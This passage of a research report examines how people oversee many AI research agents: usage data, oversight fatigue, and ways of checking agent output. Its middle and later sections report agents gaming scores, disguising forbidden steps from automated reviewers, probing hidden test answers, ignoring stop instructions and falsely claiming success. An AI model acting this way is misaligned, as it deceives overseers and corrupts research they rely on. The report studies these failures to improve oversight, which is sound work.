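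METR's staff study AI systems, so they resemble alignment researchers more than most engineers do. But the data cover only seven of them, using one tool for one month. The transcripts record coding and related tasks, so they would mostly omit time spent deciding what the results meant. The models are also several generations old, and newer agents may run longer between check-ins.

### Larger groups of software engineers

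Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* covers far more people in much less detail. Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, analyzed about 19 million rows of Claude Code activity over 30 days. At their busiest moment, 84 percent of users had one or two sessions active, 11.4 percent had three, and 4.7 percent had four or more.

The people who reached four or more agents at once still spent over 80 percent of their active time with a single agent. They had two running for 13.8 percent of the time and four or more for 3.9 percent. Counting "four or more" as four gives an average of about 1.3 agents, within the range of METR's six lighter users.

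The 84 percent figure is less informative than it looks, because many of those people had barely used the tool. The median person who never ran more than one session was active for 0.7 hours in the month, compared with 32.5 hours for the median person who reached four. This difference also undermines the comparison of commits (saved changes to a codebase) per hour, in which the second group made more, because the median person in the first group had hardly started using the tool.

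Jellyfish concludes that human attention limits how many agents people run. It says it can't verify this, and offers a second explanation, that some agents were working in the background and needed little attention. The agents may also have finished too quickly to overlap, or the user may not have had a second task ready. Jellyfish's data do not include subagents or other companies' tools, and they do not show whether two sessions belonged to the same project, so they can't be converted into workstreams. Jellyfish is a vendor that recommends new infrastructure for managing agents, so it has an interest in its conclusion about attention, though less obviously in the counts.

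Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, looked at output instead. It studied 41 core contributors to the public code for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and adapted METR's method to 7,524 finished changes that contributors had merged into the code. Three language models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to write each change without AI, and Epoch took the middle estimate. It then added up the hours for each person and day:

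| Quarter | Days on which the 41 people contributed | Days with at least 12 hours' worth of work | Days with at least 24 hours' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July to September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October to December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January to March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April to June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Epoch highlights the rise from 2 percent in the first row to 8 percent in the last. The 2 percent is only two days out of 101, so the roughly 1 percent in the second half of 2025 is a better starting point, and it makes the rise look steeper.

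An engineer who finishes more than 24 hours' worth of work in one day must have had a lot of help. That help could have come from several agents or from one fast agent, and Epoch did not count them. Even these engineers produced less than 12 hours' worth of work on three-quarters of the days in the latest quarter. The estimates are also rough. For a typical change, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch treats the results as an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

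### Company totals at OpenAI and Anthropic

The two companies that have published the most about their own use of agents both published those accounts in September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labor, or about 25 hours of agent time per person per working day. This could mean that each researcher had three agents running during the workday, or one running day and night.

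Individual researchers also differed widely from the average. The median researcher, ranked by use, spent more than $600 a day on agents at OpenAI's public prices, while the researcher at the 90th percentile spent more than $7,000. A few people with very large numbers of agents could account for much of the 3.1 average. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organization as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

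OpenAI says that more of its researchers now run four or more agents at once. OpenAI counts each person's peak for the day and includes subagents, so a researcher who starts one agent would count if that agent ran three subagents for ten minutes, even though the researcher had only one report to read.

Anthropic's figures are larger and even harder to interpret. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces measurements of how much of the research AI performs, how people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February.

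The total of 30,000 agents can't be converted into workstreams per person, because it was given without the number of people directing them or the number of agents working on each question. If 1,000 people were directing the agents, each would have 30, and if 3,000 were, each would have 10. With nine agents on every question, as in the April study, each person would have about three workstreams in the first case and about one in the second. If every agent had its own question, they would have 30 and 10. The calculation would be even less meaningful if agents started other agents. Probably few of the 30,000 were doing alignment research, since only about 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development in a sample week in July went to safety work.

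The 26 percent figure instead comes from a scale developed by Epoch AI, which Anthropic used to rate AI's role in its work. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without any person involved. At AL3, AI "collaborates", meaning it can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5. Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other records of its work.

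A shift from AL3 to AL4 suggests that agents can run longer between check-ins. But the scale doesn't measure supervision time, which might be ten minutes or half a day for an AL4 task. The percentage describes how Anthropic and its models divide the work on each task, so it would be the same whether each person had one such task or twenty.

METR has since examined Anthropic from the inside. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, its staff had access to internal data and interviewed employees. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their main conclusion, that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In informal polls, employees who used the most capable internal model put their own productivity at around 12 times what it would have been without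 AI. That is double what staff had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

If both numbers were right, something other than individual speed would be holding the company back, possibly the time needed to judge results or computing power. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because a faster employee does not make a company faster by the same amount. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't examine it.

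### How often people step in

In the same September statement, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, meaning a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also reported that, over the previous six months, more than half of its agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

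This does not contradict the announcement, because the definition includes human direction, but it does mean that tasks much shorter than "a few days" usually still needed someone to step in. Suppose each such task independently has a 50% chance of needing help. The chance that a person is left alone until all the tasks finish is then one in sixteen with four tasks and one in sixty-four with six.

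OpenAI's figure is still too coarse to give a neglect time or an interaction time. Like METR's time horizons, the four to eight hours measure how long the work would take a person, not how long the agent ran. "One or more" interventions could mean anything from correcting one file path to changing the plan a dozen times. OpenAI doesn't say how long the interventions took, or how many were necessary rather than made early out of caution.

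The selection of tasks matters more for alignment research. The figure covers only successes, so it leaves out tasks that failed because nobody intervened and tasks that failed despite intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether each task had succeeded and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. Such tasks are common in alignment research, and a director would expect to spend the most time on them.

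The log from Pando, the interpretability project, is a much smaller sample but comes from safety research. It contains 22 messages in 25.5 hours, or about one every 70 minutes. At that rate, a director with six such workstreams would send a message roughly every 12 minutes. Only three of the messages suggested a research direction, about one every eight and a half hours, so most were not about the part of the work that Leike and Africa want to reserve for people. Pando's agents also had a score to improve, and none of these sources includes a comparable log for a question without one.

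Anthropic reports a different kind of intervention, in which a monitor checks every action by agents on its internal systems before it happens. In August the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system reviews transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated checks, and about 50 of those reach a person. These rates are low because the monitors check for dangerous behavior, and neither would catch an agent that spent a week on a worthless experiment without breaking a rule.

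OpenAI also sorted its agents' work by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Between January and August 2026 every category grew, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a tiny share of the agents' output. This fits a division of labor in which people choose the questions, but the evidence is weak because OpenAI measured the amount of text, and a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence while the project's code may run to thousands of lines.

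### Fatigue from overseeing AI

These counts don't measure how running several agents affects the person. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard Business Review article, reports a Boston Consulting Group survey on that question of 1,488 full-time workers at large US companies.

Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) describes a survey that asked whether people had ever become mentally exhausted from using or overseeing AI tools more than their minds could cope with. Of those who used AI, 14 percent said yes. They described a buzzing feeling, or a fog that made it hard to concentrate and slowed their decisions. People who used several tools or oversaw several agents were the most at risk. Bedard and colleagues link this exhaustion to more errors, decision fatigue and an intention to quit.

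The rate varied by type of job, and ITPro lists 26 percent in marketing, 19 percent in human resources, 18 percent in software engineering and about 9 percent in management and leadership. Directing agents involves some of an engineer's work and some of a manager's. The lower rate among managers might mean that experience with delegating protects people, or only that managers used AI less intensively.

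The survey also asked about productivity. Fortune (2026) reports that people who used more AI tools were not always more productive, and The Work Forward's *AI Brain Fry*, a newsletter article, says that productivity starts to drop "after working with 3 or more AI tools simultaneously". This is the closest any of these studies comes to a number at which things get worse, but the wording leaves unclear whether the third tool helped or hurt.

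Even an exact threshold would be hard to apply to a director, who might steer five workstreams through a single tool, while someone else might use a chatbot, a slide generator and a meeting transcriber for one project. The survey also relies on self-reported fatigue and output. To answer yes to its main question, a person has to decide that AI caused the fatigue, and "ever" could refer to one bad afternoon. People who were already overloaded may have turned to more tools to catch up, so the number of tools could be a result of the strain as well as a cause.

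The survey also found that replacing routine or repetitive tasks with AI can reduce the fatigue, according to Bedard and co-writer Gabriella Kellerman. If so, the load depends less on how much work AI does than on how much of it a person has to watch and evaluate. A finance director they quote spent a session with AI reframing ideas and organizing material, by the end "couldn't even comprehend" whether the result made sense, and had to come back to it the next day. A research director in that state could still approve an agent's next step, and the log described earlier would record it as an ordinary check-in.

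### How far the drone experiments carry over

Experiments on people who supervise several vehicles improve on the evidence above because the experimenters control the conditions and can see whether the mission succeeded. But everyone in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment supervised four simulated drones, so it can't show how many drones it takes for performance to fall. To estimate that number, they relied on their formula and on the earlier studies behind the 70 percent limit on busy time.

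The 70 percent figure is easier to apply to research than a number of drones would be, because it is based on how much of a person's time the work takes. A check-in on a research agent may last half an hour, while a drone may need only seconds. Person A at METR typed to his agents in about 68 ten-minute windows a day, which suggests that he was well past 70 percent for most of a normal working day. This is only suggestive, because one short message counts as a whole window. METR still estimated large time savings for him, but it did not measure how many mistakes he missed.

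Drone operators must decide which vehicle to look at next and notice when one needs help, and this is the part of their task most like directing research. A director running six agents has the same problem, and the long delays that Cummings and Mitchell measured are a good reason to expect directors to notice trouble late too. The comparison is probably best for workstreams with a trusted score, where a stalled number on a screen is much like a drone that has stopped moving.

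The tasks differ more in what happens after the person notices. A drone operator carries out a mission set by someone else and learns within minutes whether a decision was wrong. A director reading an agent's report may have to decide whether a null result means the hypothesis is false or the test was too small, and may not find out for weeks. Adding more check-ins to the day could make these judgments worse before it causes any visible delay. The drone results may therefore overstate a director's limit on open questions, though the researchers in these studies have not tested this.

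### The comparison that would settle it

None of the measurements above compared researchers who were assigned different numbers of workstreams. METR, Jellyfish and OpenAI observed people who had chosen how many agents to run, so differences in the number of agents are mixed with differences in skill, working hours and type of task. METR's earlier randomized trial, in 2025, had developers work on one issue at a time, with or without AI. METR now says that this design may have understated what AI can do, and recommends that future trials let people work on several issues at once or give them larger issues that suit several agents.

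Letting people choose how many workstreams to run would measure the benefit of AI more fairly, but to find out how many are too many, the experimenter has to set the number. Each director could spend one week with two workstreams and another with six, in random order, on questions of similar difficulty. The experimenter would plant errors in some of the agents' reports, such as a baseline from the wrong model, and record how many the director caught.

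Such an experiment could be fairly small. Suppose directors catch 80 percent of the errors with two workstreams and 60 percent with six. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, about 80 planted errors in each condition would give a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Ten directors with eight planted errors each per week would reach that number, although one director's catches are not fully independent of each other, so a careful design would use more. At the April study's $22 per agent-hour, six workstreams of one agent each would cost about $5,300 per director for a 40-hour week. The greater expense would be two weeks of ten experienced researchers' time, which is the resource the arrangement is meant to save.

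## Checking the agents' results

Planting errors in agents' reports would measure how many mistakes directors miss in the reports they read, but directors never open most of what their agents write. A single instruction can set off a hundred experiments, so checking takes more work as the agents produce more, while steering takes more work only when they need more decisions.

### How the reading adds up

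The August study of ten alignment failures produced 1,601 training methods, and the agents wrote a description of each one. If a director needs 15 minutes to read a description without the code, which is a guess, reading them all would take about 400 hours, or ten working weeks. Reading only the top three on each of the ten leaderboards would take 7.5 hours.

The same calculation for a single workstream shows why checking can limit a director to fewer workstreams than steering does. Each failure had about 160 methods on average, so reading them all would take 40 hours. The runs lasted 48 hours at most, so the agents produced at least 50 minutes of reading for every hour they worked. A director reading for eight hours a day could keep up with one workstream only by stopping the agents after nine or ten hours each day, whereas the queue calculation with 20-minute check-ins allowed four.

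Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, ran into this limit outside alignment. They told groups of commercial coding agents to keep making progress on a topic or a whole field, mostly in optimization theory and physical science. They supplied no scientific ideas, so they had very little steering to do. Within the first day of one run, the agents had written more notes than the two researchers could read in a week. A few weeks later, the researchers had 1,699 pages of drafts and proposals, which they estimate would take them months to review fully.

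Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Of those who save time with AI, 46 percent spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

### What selective reading misses

It makes sense for a director to read the top three methods, since those are the ones they are likely to report, but this reveals little about how the agents worked. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4 percent) for cheating, and only one of the 39 reached a top three. It was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked, so its description would have looked honest.

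A random sample gives a better picture. If 2.4 percent of methods involve cheating, the chance that a sample of 50 contains at least one is:

1 − 0.976⁵⁰ ≈ 0.70

The director would have a 30 percent chance of spending 12.5 hours reading and finding no evidence of cheating. Raising the chance of finding some to 95 percent would take a sample of about 120, or 30 hours of reading.

The director also has to recognize the cheating. If a careful reader notices half of the cases, the chance of finding one in a sample of 50 drops to about 45 percent. Rarer kinds of cheating are harder to find. Ten methods used training data that imitated a benchmark, and a sample of 50 would include at least one of them only about 27 percent of the time. Sampling is a reasonable way to estimate how common a problem is, but catching a rare and serious problem requires checking every method, which only software can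 do.

### Write-ups frozen before the results

Before training, each August agent wrote a description that gave the motivation, the training objective as an equation, the data source, and the settings, and declared that the method used no benchmark data. The system then froze the text and attached it to the result.

This rules out rationales invented afterwards and gives the director something much shorter than a transcript to read. It does not prevent an agent from submitting the same method repeatedly, and it works only if the agent describes the method honestly. Some agents planned their descriptions to get past the reviewer. One planned to emphasize how general its training examples were, although it had modeled them on a benchmark.

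Some researchers would go further and have the first agent submit only instructions, from which a second agent would build the method. The second agent's version would be scored, so the score would fall if the instructions left out the part that made the method work. This would give the director some assurance that the instructions were complete, but every method would have to be built twice. Nobody has reported whether this works at scale.

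### Automated readers

Chen and colleagues had two automated readers check each method before any training began. One read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data, answers from a stronger model, or answers the agent had written itself. The other compared the code with the description and rejected the method if the two differed in any way that mattered or the description left out a detail needed to repeat the run. If the agent made any edit to the code after approval, the method had to pass again before the scoring program would accept it.

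A third check came after each run. A model read the full record of every method, including the agent's reasoning, in chunks, and rated how suspicious each chunk was from 1 to 5. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed every flagged record in full. The 39 confirmed cases fell into three overlapping groups:

| What the agent did or tried | Methods | Reached a top three |
|---|---|---|
| Re-ran an unchanged method, hoping that noise would raise the score | 26 | 1 |
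| Built training data that imitated a benchmark | 10 | 0 |
| Tried to disguise a forbidden step from the automated reader | 8 | 0 |

The 2.4 percent includes only the cases the system caught, and Chen and colleagues did not measure how many it missed. They also say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and the quoted plans come from reasoning the agents wrote out openly. An agent that planned its cheating without writing it down would be harder to catch.

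A study from outside Anthropic gives some evidence of what automated readers miss. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested several AI models and two commercial review tools on ten psychology papers containing 100 planted errors. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, because they tended to miss different ones. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

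An agent may try 20 random seeds and report only the best one. To catch such omissions, the director should require a fixed list of facts, such as the number of attempts, and have software check that list against the logs. Using models from different developers to check the work should also help. The August agents and the model that approved their code were both Opus 4.8, so they may well have had the same blind spots. To avoid this problem, Gusev and Bernal Neira had one company's models check work produced with another's.

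Automated checkers seem particularly weak at comparing a paper with its code. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a test in which the checkers found failed runs when they had the logs, but were worse at noticing that a paper and its code disagreed. *FARS* (2026) describes a system that writes research papers without human help. It warns that the methods in such papers can differ from the code, and that current automated reviewers are not designed to notice. The system's developers paired expert reviewers with a separate audit of each paper's source files.

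False alarms also take up the director's time. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of 20 computer architecture submissions. The AI reviews recovered most of the human comments, especially the severe ones, but also raised many points that were not real problems. Suppose an automated reader caught all 39 cheating methods and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the honest ones. The director would have 117 flags to read, two-thirds of them false, which would take 29 hours at 15 minutes each. Having a second model review the flags, as Chen and colleagues did, reduces the reading time, but that model may also dismiss real cases.

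### Held-out tests and new datasets

The April study shows how hard it is to stop agents from gaming a score. Wen and colleagues kept the correct answers out of the agents' workspaces and had the agents send predictions to a separate scoring program. Some agents still worked out hidden answers by changing their predictions and watching how the score moved. Some trained many copies of a model with different random seeds, kept the one that scored best by chance, and built on it. On the coding data, agents ran the programs to see which were correct, so they learned nothing about training a strong model from a weak teacher.

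None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. When they patched the system, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very tight, at around ten over hundreds of hours.

The August design closed off some of these routes. Agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, and the scoring program ran it on held-out data. That data belonged to a separate user account, so the operating system blocked the agents from reading it. The agents received only total scores.

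Luck can still inflate an agent's results. If an agent re-runs an unchanged method ten times, its best score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true score. Retraining the top three methods with three new random seeds each will usually lower the score of a method that won by luck. This takes nine half-hour runs, or 4.5 GPU-hours, for each failure, and the director has only nine numbers to read.

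Held-out tests can share a flaw with the scored tests. The April shortcuts, for example, also worked on the questions set aside as unfamiliar. Replication on an entirely new dataset is therefore a stronger check. The April method that worked on math but failed on code depended on the strong model's own guesses before training, which were much weaker on code.

A director who replicates a method this way also learns what it depends on. The production trial on Claude Sonnet 4 failed for a similar reason, and a quick measurement of the untrained model's preferences on production data might have predicted the failure.

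Agents can do much of the work of replicating results. Anthropic reports that models' scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. A fresh agent can therefore re-run a finished experiment and check the result, but the director still has to decide whether the experiment tested the claim.

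### What the director still has to read

For the August study, a reasonable reading list would be the top three methods for each failure, the 39 confirmed cases of cheating and a random 50 of the rest. Reading these methods, about 120 in all, would take 30 hours, or three hours per failure. Preparing the benchmarks probably took another three to five hours per failure. A director could therefore handle at most five or six such workstreams in a 40-hour week, with no time left for check-ins or other work.

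The random 50 are worth keeping even though they take nearly half of that time. They are the only part of the list not selected using the leaderboard or an automated reader, so they are the only way to find a kind of cheating that both have missed.

The director has to look for different faults than software testing does. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) points out that tests can at least partly check whether software meets its requirement, but in research the requirement is a claim, which usually has no set of tests. Agents also make many small decisions that can lead a project away from what the researcher wanted. The paper proposes that a person check the work at four fixed decision points, and that a separate report record which decisions came from the person and which from the AI. A director could use that report to quickly find the choices nobody made deliberately.

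### Runs that look better or worse than they were

In August 2026, one team published an account of why its automated alignment runs had been hard to study. In each run, four to six Claude agents worked for up to 16 hours and submitted up to a couple of hundred findings. A hidden test scored the findings for a public leaderboard. The team also copied an agent's conversation partway through a run, asked the copy what it was trying to do, and had a judge model rate from 0 to 100 how well the agent's goal matched the researcher's.

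One run was supposed to teach a model sets of invented associations. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. The interviews showed that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor, another was optimizing directly for the hidden test, and a third had spent more than ten submissions on near-copies of one configuration, hoping for a lucky score. None of this ruined the run, but the team suspects that a researcher who already has an impression of how a run went will ask an AI to search the logs for what they expect to find.

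In another run, agents had to give a model a hidden behavior that would survive further training. The score reached its maximum almost immediately, so the agents built harder tests and used them to improve their methods. The team considers this its most successful run by far, but the results were hard to verify because the agents' descriptions of their work became steadily harder to understand.

The third run had no reliable measure. Agents had to gather evidence for a blog post, and a model scored the result. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed, because the agents had decided the model's scores were noisy and kept resubmitting it. Telling them to stop did not work, apparently because they gave more weight to the original instruction to raise the score than to later ones. The researcher wrote off a second attempt entirely, but the interviews showed that it included periods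 of real research. One agent that had restarted with a fresh memory began collecting new data, then lost first place and went back to chasing the score.

This evidence comes from three tasks by one team, and the blog post had a fixed conclusion, which may have encouraged the agents to treat honesty as optional. The interviews are also weak evidence, because an agent can lie and a question about its goals may change how it behaves. Comparing its answers with what it submitted is safer than relying on either alone.

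Across these studies, each check has a typical gap and a sign that it has stopped working:

| Check | What gets past it | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen write-up | Repeated attempts at the same method | Several write-ups describe the same method in new words |
| Automated reader | Omissions, and faults it shares with the agent | It approves everything, or flags so much that the director stops looking |
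| Held-out test | Shortcuts that exist in both datasets | The scored benchmarks improve while the held-out test stays flat |
| New dataset | A shared mistake about what the tests measure | The method works only after someone changes it |
| Director's reading | Anything the director never opens | The director accepts results without asking any questions |

### How a program of honest agents could still be wrong

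These checks deal mainly with single results. Bowkis and colleagues argue that a research program could pass extensive human checks and still reach a disastrously wrong conclusion, even if no agent sabotages anything.

Their argument starts from what the program has to deliver, which is an estimate of the probability that the next AI system is not scheming, that is, not secretly pursuing a hidden goal. They call this estimate an overall safety assessment, and developers would use it to decide whether to deploy the system.

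The estimate involves the fuzzy judgments described earlier, including some that people consistently get wrong. Developers also train agents partly to produce work that people approve of, and this training does nothing to remove mistakes that people cannot see. The mistakes that remain will then be mostly the ones reviewers are worst at catching, so a review that finds nothing wrong is weaker evidence than it would be for a colleague's work. Agents also produce more work, which pushes reviewers to hurry.

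Experiments can also share errors, as in the earlier example of ten studies that rest on one assumption, and their reviewers may share biases. Running a hundred more studies on the same assumption does not reduce the risk that it is false, but a developer who treats the studies as independent will wrongly conclude that each new result does.

Selecting a few key studies would make the shared assumptions easier to trace, but the conclusions would then depend on the judgment of whoever selects them. A director who reads only the top of a leaderboard has a similar problem, because the score determines which results the director sees.

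Other sciences can often recover from such errors because later experiments expose them. In alignment, deploying a misaligned system may be what exposes the error. Bowkis and colleagues also describe a plan in which each approved system helps assess its successor, so mistakenly approving a misaligned system would let it help assess the next one.

Bowkis and colleagues' evidence that agents already produce convincing errors comes partly from AI companies' own reports. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. The rate in the August study was much lower, at 2.4 percent, perhaps because those agents had ways to make honest progress. If so, a director should check most closely when a workstream has stalled. The rest of the argument is mainly a prediction about future systems,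 and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch.

### Replies from people who have run the agents

Chen and colleagues cite this argument and reply that it hardly applies to their task, because they use benchmarks chosen in advance, not a person's opinion, to decide whether a fix works. That is a fair point about the fix, but the director still has to judge whether better benchmark scores mean a safer model, and Chen and colleagues themselves say that the benchmarks are only proxies.

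In Wen and colleagues' experience, verifying the agents' solutions took far less time than proposing them would have. The solutions used familiar tools, such as consistency checks and signals from inside the model. This is good evidence that checking one good idea is quicker than coming up with it. It is also consistent with checking being the bottleneck, because agents produce so many ideas. At 15 minutes a method, checking would be 32 times faster than the eight hours that human researchers in the August study could spend on an idea, but checking all 1,601 methods would still take ten weeks.

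Wen and colleagues also had a score that made a wrong solution easy to spot. They expect agents rewarded only for results to eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify, and they suggest training them to do work that people can follow.

Gusev and Bernal Neira have checked only part of their agents' output, but found no major scientific error. For several results, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof) has confirmed the main claim. No such program exists for checking a claim that a model is honest, so their experience is less encouraging for alignment than for mathematics.

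Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to make checking more reliable. One team of agents could hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them, which would show what kinds of error get through. They also suggest having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies, chosen so that another agent could predict the original conclusions from them alone. People would have less to read and fewer hidden connections to trace. Nobody has yet shown that either idea works for alignment research.

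### What happened to code review

Software companies reached this problem earlier and have measured it better. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. With so much more code to check, human review "has become a new bottleneck". An automated reviewer now reads proposed changes before they go in. When Anthropic tested it on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Human reviewers had missed these bugs, so that is a useful gain, but about two-thirds of them would still have got through.

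*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. The company nearly reached it in the tenth month. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times.

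| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |

The company now handled 310 pull requests for every 100 it used to handle. If the percentages and the volumes start from the same period, about 11 of the original 100 had no human review, compared with 99 of the 310, and the number that received a written comment from a person rose from 39 to about 65. The number of reviewers grew by a similar proportion, and the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. The typical reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled. People could apparently do only a fixed amount of careful review, and the extra pull requests got a quick approval or no human review.

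The effect on quality is unclear. The share of changes that developers later reversed and the rate of follow-up fixes did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that these measures miss defects, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. The data also come from one company, which had generous AI budgets.

Engineers disagree about how involved people should be. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the software company StrongDM's instructions to its agents, which forbid people from reviewing the code. Other engineers insist that people must remain accountable at every step.

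A director has one advantage over these reviewers, who handle pull requests that developers want merged. The director can ignore most of the 1,601 methods without putting anything unsafe into use. But the software company could count reversals and outages, and a director who accepts a wrong conclusion about a model's honesty may get no such sign of the mistake. Approving work quickly and waiting to see what breaks is therefore a worse strategy in alignment research than in software.

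He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review and how closely, and decide in advance which changes can go in without a person reading them. A director could do the same for each workstream, listing before the run which results need a full reading and recording afterwards which ones got it. If the second list is repeatedly shorter than the first, the director should start fewer runs.

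## Planning the director's day and delegating supervision to agents

A director has to fit check-ins, reading and choosing new questions into one working day, and faster agents return results sooner. In early 2026, researchers at METR acted out such a day with imaginary agents to learn what it would be like.

### METR's two simulated days

Thomas Kwa ran the exercise and set aside two hours for it. He published an account in March 2026. A manager and two researchers from METR played themselves, with the priorities they had at the time. They pretended to have agents with a time horizon of about 200 hours, which METR expected to exist within 12 to 18 months. Real agents in February 2026 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Nothing else changed, so the players still studied the models of February 2026 and waited for people outside METR to answer email.

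Kwa specified how capable the imaginary agents were. On tasks with a checkable result, they succeeded 50 percent of the time if the task would take a person 200 hours, and 80 percent of the time if it would take 40 hours. On vaguer tasks, Kwa decided how well they did. Given the relevant context, they wrote as well as a new METR employee.

Each turn simulated half a day and lasted 15 minutes. The players spent five minutes on a standup meeting and ten filling in a shared spreadsheet with what they and their agents did in each simulated hour. They completed four turns, or two simulated days.

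Most people estimated that they had worked three to five times faster than with February's tools. Kwa asks readers not to make much of the number, because the players may have been optimistic about what they would finish. He points out that if a horizon 17 times longer makes people three times faster, speed grows as the horizon to the power 0.39, so each doubling of the horizon makes a team about 31 percent faster. Even if people were five times faster, the gain per doubling would be only 48 percent.

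The players' own attention slowed them down. Agents built each idea as soon as someone thought of it. When a task was easy for the agents, the players spent their time understanding the results, and when it was hard, they spent it checking them. By the second day, one researcher was fully occupied with understanding what his colleagues' agents had built. Choosing between ideas also became harder, because a player who could have the top three built at once had little reason to build only the best. Kwa expects projects to become much harder to manage as a result, even with good dashboards. He had seen the same themes in two earlier trials with one player each.

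### Three practices the game suggested

Kwa thinks agents of this kind could do about 200 hours of human work overnight, but only on long tasks with a well-defined metric. Researchers would therefore have to arrange their projects so that such a task is ready each evening.

Current agents often make poor use of a long overnight run. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes one run in which agents tuning code for graphics processors repeatedly declared their solutions optimal and waited, despite restarts and prompts to continue. In another, two agents built the same feature from the same starting point and got the same score. The paper also cites a comparison in which long coding sessions improved faster than a set of independent attempts at first but later fell behind. For a fixed budget, several shorter sessions can therefore beat one long one. A director could restart each agent every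 few hours with a written record of what the team has already tried.

Kwa also expects that researchers may start many long experiments before they know whether the project needs them. Suppose a director runs ten experiments that each cost $200 and take two days, and the project needs only four. The other six waste $1,200, but starting early saves up to eight days of waiting, which works out to $150 a day if all eight are saved. That is cheap if the director doesn't read the six unneeded results, but reading them at half an hour each would also take three hours of the director's time.

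Tom Cunningham, one of the players, imagined agents that predict how other people will respond. Every report would come with the agent's best guess at particular colleagues' comments, the results of a survey not yet launched, and the benchmark scores. He would revise the report until he could learn as much as possible from the real responses, then send it out. A recorded guess would also help a director notice a surprising result. But a model that predicts a reviewer's objections may overlook the same flaws as the model that wrote the report, so a director can use the predictions to prepare for human review but not to replace it.

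### Fast inner loops and slow outer ones

Kwa pictures a future project as nested loops. In the inner loop, an agent writes and tests code in minutes. In the middle loop, a person looks at the results and runs short experiments, which takes hours. The outer loop takes days or weeks and includes peer review, collecting data from people, and long training runs. Agents speed up the inner loop enormously but barely affect the outer one.

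His example is an imagined METR paper on whether several AI models could jointly sabotage research while a monitor watches them. He expects it to take 42 days, including about eight hours of agent work. An AI company's review of the findings before publication takes 14 of those days, and waiting for access to an unreleased model takes ten. Even if the agents worked instantly, the project would be less than one percent shorter.

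Long waits leave time for other projects. Kwa expects researchers to run several at once, with agents keeping them briefed, until switching between projects takes too much effort. After that, he thinks they will put extra work into improving each project instead of adding another. An alignment project on small models has much shorter waits (the August agents trained each method in about half an hour), so its director has fewer chances to work on something else.

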